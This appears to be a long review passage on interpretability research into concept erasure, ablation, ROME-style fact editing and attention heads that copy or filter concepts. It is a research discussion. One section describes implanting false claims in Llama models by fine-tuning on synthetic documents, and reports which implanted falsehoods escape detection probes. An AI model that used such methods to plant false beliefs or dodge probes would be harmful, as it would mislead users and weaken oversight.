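*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gives an early example of a removal that looked complete on only one measure. The paper studies word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They debiased words such as "nurse" by setting this projection to zero, so the debiased vectors automatically showed no bias on that measure.

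Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before debiasing and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". For another method, which tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training, the clustering accuracy was 85.6 percent. These tests show that gender information remained in the vectors, but not that any particular system would use it.

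A property can also remain decodable in a transformer after one direction is removed. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe regained the original accuracy in every case. So if removing one direction doesn't affect a task, the task may still need the property. When Jiang instead used repeated projections and compared them with random subspaces of the same size, most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant.

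Jiang's result favours the method that did so much damage in BERT, but the two findings are compatible. Removing one direction is often not enough, which refitting the probe can detect. Removing several hundred is too much, which can be detected by removing the same number of random directions for comparison.

Some concepts may not be removable in any clear sense. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared two edits to grammatical number in BERT's final layer that used the same classifiers. One edit projected out the classifiers' directions, and the other moved the activation across their decision boundaries, changing singular to plural. They used a separately trained probe to score how completely each edit worked. Changing the value scored 1, the maximum, while removing it scored 0.33. With two possible values, a score of 0.33 means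 the probe still assigned an average probability of about 83 percent to one of them, when complete removal would have brought it to 50 percent.

Canby and colleagues think the problem is with removal itself. Replacing "boy" with "boys" changes the noun's number but can't remove it, because every English noun is singular or plural. The scoring probe's training data also included no activations without a number, so its confidence may partly reflect unfamiliar input. For this reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, restricts erasure to medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, and doesn't apply it to gender or occupation.

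### Copies, backups and counterweights

A model may also hold several copies of a concept. For example, an activation might contain the same information about sentence structure twice. A probe can work from only one copy, which may not be the one the model uses. An edit based on the probe would then change the wrong copy and leave the output the same.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for duplicate copies of syntactic information in BERT. In a version trained to answer questions, they estimated how much information the activations held about each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimate was 2.7 units for one half of the dimensions, 2.8 for the other half, and only 2.8 for all of them together, so almost all the information in one half was also in the other.

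Their remedy was a dropout probe, which ignores a different random part of the activation each time during training so that it can't rely on one copy of the information. The researchers then used it to change the activations from one reading of an ambiguous sentence to another. One example was "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" This swaps information rather than removing it, but copies cause the same problem in both cases. Earlier probes had suggested that the question-answering model didn't use sentence structure, but edits made with dropout probes changed its answers in the expected direction. Editing the correct structure into the activations also improved its performance on some difficult questions.

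The same method never shifted the probabilities by more than 1 percent in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tucker and colleagues take this as a sign that these models may not use sentence structure. The null result is more convincing than it would have been with ordinary probes, because the method had already worked on a related model.

Later parts of a model can also hide a real dependence by compensating for what was removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from language models and found that another layer would partly make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the effect.

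Some of this compensation comes from a component that was opposing the deleted one, rather than from a backup that takes over. In the task with Mary and John, some heads in GPT-2 Small promote the correct name and others work against them. Suppose one head adds 10 points to the score for "Mary" and a later head, responding to the first, subtracts 6. Deleting the first head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. The later head seems to repair the damage, but it has only stopped subtracting. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair works this way, and that the opposition is already present in the intact model.

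If there is a counterweight, a small drop means the first head's net contribution was only 4 points, but if there is a backup, the model may depend heavily on the concept and have another way to get it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main components first, then measuring which previously unimportant ones begin to matter.

### One removal, several tasks

Recent studies check more readouts after each removal. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts across 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each language and concept, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most influenced it. Up to half of these features were shared across languages.

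Removing all the features shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61 percent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64 percent, so a fairly small set of features carries most of the information the probes use in many languages.

Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the features for their effect on those probes. The large effect of the shared features is the informative result.

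Probes can't show that the model uses these features, so Brinkmann and colleagues also set single features to high or low values while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. Some features with a large effect on the probes had no similar effect on what the model wrote. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the intervention for each concept and language, which makes the successes less surprising. The concepts also aren't fully separate, since singular number and masculine gender shared about 41 percent of their features.

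Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, removed concepts from Gemma 2 2B and measured the model's answers. They grouped features whose activations rose and fell together over the words of a prompt. For each country, they kept the features that appeared in its group for all three questions about its capital, currency and language.

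Setting the China group to zero changed the most likely capital from Beijing, at 97 percent, to Madrid, at 39 percent, followed by Warsaw and Rome. The model still gave a capital, but for the wrong country, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. The researchers had partly chosen the groups for changes of this kind, so the model's answers to questions that didn't involve the removed concept are a better test. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the removal.

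| Groups removed from | Country questions | Translation | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country questions | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Changing verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing a country left almost everything else intact, but removing a verb or a verb operation, such as forming the past tense, hurt performance on all three tasks. A drop in performance on several verb questions would therefore be poor evidence that those questions share a concept.

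When Deng and colleagues removed the features for one country and strengthened those for another, the answers changed to match the second country in 98 percent of trials for capitals, 93 percent for currencies and 96 percent for languages. Editing only the most influential feature still worked 83 percent of the time on average, which suggests that the group of features is not just a bundle of separate codes.

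The answer format can change how complete a removal appears. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested methods for erasing a model's knowledge of a topic. Afterwards, the models answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly than multiple-choice ones, even when the researchers had tuned the erasure for multiple choice. Some of the knowledge evidently remained, but a test with only open-ended questions would have missed it.

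### Enough to cause an answer, or needed for it

Adding a concept tests whether a representation is sufficient to produce an answer. Removing it tests whether the representation is necessary. The two tests can disagree about the same direction, as a simple case shows. Suppose a model can encode a concept in two places, a and b, and a later layer gives the corresponding answer according to one of three rules:

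| The later layer responds to | Adding a where the concept is absent | Removing a where the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
| Either a or b | Changes the answer | No effect |
| Only a and b together | No effect | Changes the answer |

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding and removing a direction for Chinese gave conflicting evidence about its role in Qwen 3.5 2B. Adding the direction at layer 18 made 99 percent of the characters in the output Chinese, compared with 3 percent for a random direction of the same length. Removing it in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters close to its normal level of 89 percent. Removal had a large effect only late in the model, reducing the share to 18 percent at layer 24. The study attributes this drop to a tendency to fall back on English and doesn't claim that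 the direction is strictly necessary.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports mostly consistent results from adding a direction and removing it. Adding the direction caused a model's responses to derail, and removing it at every layer reduced derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction is evidently necessary for most derailments, though not all.

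If adding a direction, a, changes a model's answer but removing it doesn't, a may be one of two working copies of the concept, or it may activate a normally dormant pathway. A researcher who can find the concept's other representation, b, can distinguish these cases by removing b alone. The model will lose the answer if a is normally dormant, but if a is a working copy, it will keep the answer until both are removed.

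Copies also affect comparisons between tasks. Suppose removing the code for France spoils the model's answer about the capital but not its answer about the language. The model may still use that code for both answers but have a second source for the language, such as French words elsewhere in the prompt. If replacing the code for France with the code for China changes only the capital, that is somewhat better evidence against a shared code, because the replacement conflicts with the second source, while removal leaves that source unopposed. The second source could still determine the answer, so researchers should repeat the test on prompts that contain no other clue to the country.

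## Facts rewritten in the weights and what follows from them

Most of the edits so far changed a model's activations during a single run. Researchers can also change the weights, so that the edit stays in place for every later prompt. They have mainly used such edits to rewrite single facts, for instance to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and Paris no longer has its best-known landmark. An edit that changed what the model represents about the tower should also change its answers about these consequences.

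### How ROME writes a fact into a layer

The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the activations. Then they reran each prompt with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer ("Seattle") less likely, and restored the saved activations one at a time.

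Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, MLP blocks contributed much more than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP blocks retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

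On this view, an MLP block works like a store of keys and values. Its second matrix W receives a vector k, the key, and returns the value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. ROME takes the average key k* from texts that end in "the Eiffel Tower". It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, it changes W so that k* returns v*:

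new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary over ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored values small. Multiplying the new matrix by any other key k shows what happens to the rest of the model's text:

change in the value = s · (v* − Wk*), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

Every input therefore gets the same change, scaled by how closely its key resembles the tower's. The tower itself has s = 1, and a key with s = 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. The formula has no term for the question. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model processes "Tower" before "located", so the block writes the same value whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect.

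### Why ROME seemed to edit a concept

To distinguish a changed fact from a memorised phrase, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The paraphrase test rewords the edited prompt, and the specificity test uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other landmarks in Paris. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

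| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

The two kinds of fine-tuning each failed one test, while ROME did well on both.

The text that edited models wrote was even more persuasive. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote in one continuation that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and in another that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome wrote that it was across from St Peter's Basilica. Nobody had fitted the edits to produce Lister, vaccines or the basilica, so these details looked like conclusions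 that the model had drawn from a new belief.

A simpler explanation is that v* carries a general association with Rome. Once that association is in the residual stream, or once the model has written "Rome", it can produce St Peter's from its unedited knowledge of the city alone. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome", though changing the museum's location should not affect where the model says Obama is from.

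The prompts for all these continuations also contained the subject's name. So did the paraphrases in CounterFact, which reword the question but keep the name unchanged.

### Prompts that leave out the name

The Eiffel Tower edit mostly has no effect when the prompt doesn't name the tower. Prompts about the sights of Rome produce text about the Colosseum, and prompts about the famous tower in Paris still produce "the Eiffel Tower". The same thing happens when a prompt describes a person instead of naming them. After an edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model output "English" after her name but "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

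The formula for s explains this. A description of the actress doesn't produce the key for her name at the edited layer, so the layer returns its old value. The model may still identify her, but apparently not at a position and depth where the edit can take effect.

However, an edit made under one name usually carries over to the subject's other names. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that edits carried over to aliases, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince, at least 86.8 percent of the time for every method and model they tested. The early layers evidently produce similar keys for some different names of the same person.

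Similar keys don't always represent the same concept, though. An edit that changed GPT-2's answer about what cheese is made from had no visible effect on the answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but shifted the predictions for some individual cheeses. An edit to "cheddar" shifted the prediction for "cheese" even more than the one for "cheddar". An edit to the concept of cheese should also have changed the answer for "fromage", and an edit to cheddar alone should have had less effect on cheese in general.

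### Consequences one or more steps away

Cohen and colleagues also tested the logical consequences of edits. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 questions. To avoid counting gaps in the model's knowledge as failures of an edit, they kept only edits that had worked on the original prompt and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. The table shows ROME's results on GPT-2 XL, illustrated with their example of an edit that gives Prince a new sibling.

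| Test | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 27% |
| Edited fact comes first | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 38% |
| Edited fact comes second | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 38% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 38% |

The last row shows a failure of specificity. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, and afterwards it got more than 60 percent of them wrong. We would expect this if the edited layer writes its new value before the model has processed the question. CounterFact's specificity test did not detect the problem because it uses other subjects, for which s is small.

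The errors are also evidence against the idea that the old fact simply survived in a separate code. If it had, the edited model should usually have given its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model gave the original answer in 20.5 percent of these failures and avoided answering in 45 percent, writing text such as "unknown". In the rest, it named something wrong or wrote unrelated text. Much of the damage therefore came from general disruption around the subject.

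The researchers also tested whether the models were simply too weak to work out the consequences. They left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". On randomly chosen facts, LLaMA then averaged 82.5 percent across the six types of test, compared with 48.7 percent after a ROME edit, so it could work out most of the consequences when it had the fact in a form it could use.

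Questions with several steps gave even worse results. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built chains of two to four facts, such as the United Kingdom's prime minister and that person's spouse. They changed one or more of the facts and asked only about the end of the chain ("Who is married to the British Prime Minister?"). Each question came in three wordings, and the model got credit if it answered at least one correctly.

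Before any edit, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every separate fact and correctly answered 40.5 percent of the multi-step questions. After ROME edits, it could still recall all the facts, old and new, for 84.6 percent of the chains. If it had combined them as well as before, it should have answered about 34 percent of the questions (0.846 × 40.5), but it answered 7.4 percent.

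Letting the model write out its reasoning raised this to 19.9 percent, about half its score in the same format before the edits. Written reasoning can help because it puts the edited subject's name into the text, where the edit can act on it, and then the new answer, which the model can combine with its ordinary knowledge. On a second set of questions, about real changes such as a new head of government, ROME inserted every edited fact, but the model correctly answered only 0.3 percent of the multi-step questions directly and 11.3 percent with written reasoning.

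These failures don't show that the model lacks an internal representation of the intermediate step, since the concept swaps on two-hop questions changed many answers by editing that step directly. ROME changes what one layer returns for a name, and that edit may be too early, too late or at the wrong token to affect the answer when the model retrieves the fact in a different way.

### Reversed questions

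Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction. A researcher has to make two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how one-sided the edits are, and later extended their tests to newer models. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England. The reversed question is "What is the capital of England?", to which the edited model should answer "Paris". They also asked a yes-or-no version that names both places. They removed any case where the model already gave the desired answer, so an unedited model scores zero on both. These are the results for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B:

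| Method | Edited direction | Paraphrases | Reversed, open question | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

AlphaEdit, a later method related to ROME, restricts the edit further to protect other stored facts, but it does no better here. For most methods, the edit didn't even make the desired answer to the reversed question more likely.

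The yes-or-no questions contain the edited subject's name, which may be why the edits had some effect on the answers. But because the model answered "no" in every case before the edits, any disturbance that made it answer "yes" more often would also have raised the score. Asking whether the capital of England is Berlin would have controlled for this.

A failed reversal is less clear evidence about the original fact. Language models often fail to learn "B is A" from text that only states "A is B", a limitation that researchers call the reversal curse. A model may therefore have learned the two directions of an ordinary fact separately, from different sentences. An edit could then replace one direction perfectly and leave the other unchanged, as when a country swap changes the capital but not the language. ROME's loss of other facts about the same subject is harder to explain this way.

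### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Later work compared ROME-style edits with other ways of changing a model's beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

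The researchers tried three methods. For the first, they had another language model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they split each claim and its background into single-sentence edits. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. They generated 40,000 documents consistent with the claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained the model on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

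Their tests cover three properties. Generality is whether the model applies the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The third property is how similar the model's internal representation of the claim is to those of true statements, which they tested with probes.

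| Test | Persuasive prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the claim in related tasks | Mostly | Poorly | Mostly |
| Keeps it when challenged | Often gives way | Poorly | Mostly |
| Looks true to an ordinary truth probe | Mostly | Poorly | Mostly |
| Escapes a probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Rarely | Rarely | Only the most plausible claims |

The prompted model shows why breadth alone is a weak test of belief. Like a person who has agreed to pretend something, it used the false claim in many tasks, including ones several steps removed from the claim, but often dropped it under pressure.

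Even after training on documents, models did not consistently treat obvious falsehoods as true. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Someone who tested the model only on physics problems would have concluded that it believed the law.

For the last test in the table, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and also tested 20 claims they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe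 can pick up traces of the training documents. For example, those documents used words for surprise unusually often.

Training on documents could also spread a claim too far. Without precautions, a model trained to believe that an ALS drug had excellent trial results brought up the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special tag reduced this but didn't eliminate it. A test that counts how many answers change would give such a model a higher score for mentioning the drug where it is irrelevant.

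### Does a successful edit show where the model stores a fact?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their claim that middle MLP blocks store facts. On average, their edits generalised best at roughly the layers where restoring activations had the largest effect.

The relationship disappears for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

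rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The correlation between how well an edit worked and how strongly tracing pointed to that layer was slightly negative at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. If the edit replaces a stored fact, it should work best where tracing found that fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the edit score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last.

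Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" whenever the model discusses the Eiffel Tower. An edit at layer 6 that leads to 12 extra points for "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 17 still adds 5 points for "Paris". Success on the edited prompt shows that the edited layer can influence the answer, but most layers can do that because every layer adds to the same stream.

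This is even clearer when researchers search for the best possible edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness instead of a stored fact. They used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple truthfulness vector at those heads produced better answers than adding one at 16 random heads, by a margin far too large to be chance. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

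Wang and Veitch then trained the edit to favour truthful answers, still only at the chosen heads. This worked about as well as training the corresponding weights throughout the model. But trained edits at random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. So were edits at 5 of 24 single heads picked at random, none of which had high probe accuracy. The probed heads had done better in the first comparison because the same activations were used to choose the heads and derive the vector. Those heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may differ in some way, but editing them isn't necessary to make the model more truthful.

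More varied consequences don't solve the problem of location. The truthfulness edits improved free-text answers to questions on many subjects outside the training set, and they still worked when made at random heads. Hase and colleagues likewise found no useful relationship between tracing results and edit success when they scored edits on paraphrases or similar subjects. In the ripple tests, stating the new fact in the prompt had the broadest consequences, even though it changes no weights.

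Broad consequences are better evidence about the computations after the edited layer than about the layer itself. If an edit fitted only to the answer "Rome" also made the model place the tower in Italy and change its answer about the travel time from London, later computations would probably share a representation of the tower's location. But edits at layer 6 and layer 12 might both produce that pattern, because both could feed the same representation.

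### Breadth that training creates

This argument works only if the researcher fitted the edit to just a few of the answers. A value chosen to produce "Rome" wasn't fitted to change the model's answer about the travel time from London, so a change in that answer would be evidence of connections the model already had. Training on forty thousand documents about hot ovens, however, can teach the model the connections along with the fact.

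Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that the breadth of the effects depends heavily on how varied the training documents are. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Greater variety had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved performance on the claim's indirect consequences. By contrast, giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each sentence brought no consistent improvement.

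The small size of ROME's edit doesn't seem to be the main reason for its narrow effects. Slocum and colleagues also trained models using only rank-one weight changes, the same form as ROME's. One pass through the documents implanted the false claims much less effectively than larger updates did, but ten passes implanted them strongly. The comparison is imperfect, since this kind of training usually adjusts many matrices and ROME adjusts one.

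The implanted belief may still be real, since the trained model may well represent the baking temperature in a form that many tasks share. But training could have created that representation, in which case it wouldn't show that the original model had one. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could leave one type of consequence out of the documents, such as anything about the cost of running a bakery, and test whether the model's answers about it change anyway. Slocum and colleagues' coding tasks and budget estimates come close to this test because they look very different from the training documents. However, those documents spell out some implications of each claim, so it is hard to say how much the model had to infer.

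Training can produce the right set of answers without a shared representation. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the training methods they studied overcame the reversal curse only when the training explicitly made the model predict each of the two items in a fact. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the model had stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. Editing one entry and checking whether the other changes would test this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an editing method that deliberately makes a fact retrievable from either side of a statement. It works on models that fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and it installs keys from both sides.

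In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a dataset of relations and found that in some of them, changing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that depended on it. These models had developed a bilinear structure, in which a relation acts roughly like a matrix M that links a subject s to an object o through the product sᵀMo. The reversed product, oᵀMᵀs, gives the same number, so the model can use one stored relation to answer questions in both directions. In models without this structure, the edits left contradictions.

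The researchers edited only one fact each time, so the edit could not have supplied the other changes. But their models had learned the structure from data rich in relations, and a model trained on ordinary text may not have it. The near-zero scores on reversed questions suggest that LLaMA-3 8B either lacks such a structure for most facts or has one that ROME and AlphaEdit don't reach.

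## Which heads and layers read an edited direction

Most of the evidence so far comes from a model's answers. When one swap changes several answers, we still don't know how many parts of the model read the edited direction, or whether the same few attention heads caused every change. Researchers can investigate this by studying the model's components directly, either analyzing their weights or editing their inputs.

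### How strongly MLP blocks respond

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether later components respond more to lens vectors, the word directions they used for the country swaps, than to other directions. Their measure for MLP blocks is called gain. They feed a direction v of length 1 into the next layer's MLP block and compare the size of the output with the typical size for random directions:

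gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖ over random directions r

In roughly the first third of the model, lens vectors had a gain of about 1, similar to random directions. The gain rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For comparison, the directions that single neurons in the preceding layer write into the residual stream had a gain of about 1 throughout.

Gurnee and colleagues call the measure a first approximation, because an MLP block normally receives a whole activation, and its response to v may depend on the rest of that activation. Gain also doesn't show how many neurons respond to v. Suppose a block has 10,000 neurons, and on random input each adds an output of size 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the others. The total output then has length 100. A lens vector with a gain of 10 produces an output of length 1,000, which could come from every neuron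 responding ten times as strongly or from one neuron producing almost all of the output.

The researchers therefore also looked at neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they found the direction most similar to its input weights, choosing from equal numbers of lens vectors and directions from neurons in adjacent layers. If neither kind tended to match better, half of the closest matches would be lens vectors. The actual share was about 15 percent in the early layers and 60 to 65 percent in the middle layers.

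This suggests that many neurons read some lens vector, but there is one lens vector for every token, so sixty percent of neurons could prefer lens vectors while only a handful respond to the one for "France". A third measure comes closer to testing single concepts. For each direction, the researchers added up the squared similarities of all the neurons that matched it much better than chance would explain. Typical lens vectors scored well above random directions, though a few very close matches could also produce a high total.

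Some of this was to be expected, because the lens picks the direction that most increases the model's tendency to say a word, and a direction can do that by being amplified in the next MLP block. A fairer comparison would use directions not chosen for their effect on the output. The researchers partly did this with features from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions by reconstructing activations. The features most closely aligned with a few lens vectors had the highest gain, while the least aligned half had gains near 1. But sorting features by their similarity to lens vectors reintroduces some of the same selection for effect on the output.

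### Heads that copy a concept to later positions

Only attention can carry information about a country from early in the prompt to the end. Each head has a matrix, W, that converts the vector it reads at one position into the vector it adds at another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each matrix on gain and label preservation. Gain is again how large the output is compared with that for random directions. Label preservation measures whether the head keeps different concepts distinguishable.

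To calculate label preservation, they apply W to a lens vector such as the one for France and rank all the lens vectors by similarity to the result. The head scores 1 for that vector if France comes first, and 1/3 if Spain and Italy come ahead of it. They average these scores and subtract the average for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets zero. A head with high gain but low label preservation would pass on a strong signal in which France might no longer be distinguishable from Spain.

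The researchers ranked the heads in the middle layers on both scores, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the top 1 percent "broadcast heads". Choosing the best heads out of many will always produce some high scores, so they repeated the search for several other sets of directions. One was a copy of the lens vectors that they had turned by a random rotation R. A rotation preserves every length and angle:

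(Rv₁)·(Rv₂) = v₁·v₂

The rotated vectors for France and Spain therefore overlap exactly as much as the originals do, but they point in different directions in the activation space. The best heads for the real lens vectors had clearly higher gain and label preservation than the best heads for the rotated copy. If heads scored well merely because of how lens vectors cluster, the search should have found equally good heads for both.

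A random rotation may point the vectors towards parts of the space that the model hardly uses, which makes this control fairly easy to beat. The other comparisons are harder to beat because they use directions from the model itself. The best heads for neuron outputs and for autoencoder features moderately aligned with the lens also scored well below the broadcast heads.

### Removing the broadcast heads

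A head's weights show what it can copy, but not how much the model relies on it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
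| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

The broadcast heads evidently supply much of what the lens shows, but most next-token predictions don't depend on them. As in other removal experiments, removing the heads can have a small effect because other parts of the model compensate.

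The fall from 0.54 to 0.09 is the most striking result, but also the easiest to predict. To name a concept that the researchers added at the question, the model needs attention to carry the lens vector forward to its reply, and the researchers chose the heads whose weights copy lens vectors best. The result confirms that the weight measurements predict what the heads do in a running model. It is weaker evidence that attention also carries forward the concepts a model forms for itself. The change in the lens words on ordinary text is better evidence of that, because the researchers injected nothing.

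None of these tests checks whether several answers about one country depend on the same heads. To find out, a researcher could swap France for China only at the word "France", so that attention has to carry the new country forward, and then remove the broadcast heads one group at a time. If the answers about the capital, language and continent all reverted to those for France together, the three questions would share a route. If each answer reverted when a different group was removed, the model would be sending the same code for the country, or separate codes for it, along several routes.

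### A search criterion moved between prompts

Broadcast heads copy a concept from one place to another, while other heads use a concept to determine which positions they attend to. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector at every position it can access. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to that position.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied what these queries contain when a model picks an item from a list. When Llama 3.3 70B is given a list containing a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen and is then asked to find the fruit, certain heads in its middle layers attend mainly to the peach. The researchers took the queries from the end of such a prompt and put them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. They counted a success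 when the model's most likely choice was the fruit in the new list.

Editing one head was often too weak to change the answer. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select a group of heads that worked together, using 1,024 examples. It selected 79, fewer than 2 percent of the model's heads. They had searched only on English prompts about types of object, so prompts about other things are the better test:

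| What the model has to find | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An object of a given type | 86% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes with another | 4% |

The same number of random heads never succeeded on the first task. The rhyme result shows that the 79 heads are not a general mechanism for choosing from lists. For nationality and landmarks, the items seem to have been part of the problem. Success rose to 63 percent for nationality when the prompt first told the model to recall each person's nationality, and to 67 percent for landmarks with a similar instruction. A query for "from China" can't match the right person if that person's key doesn't yet contain a nationality.

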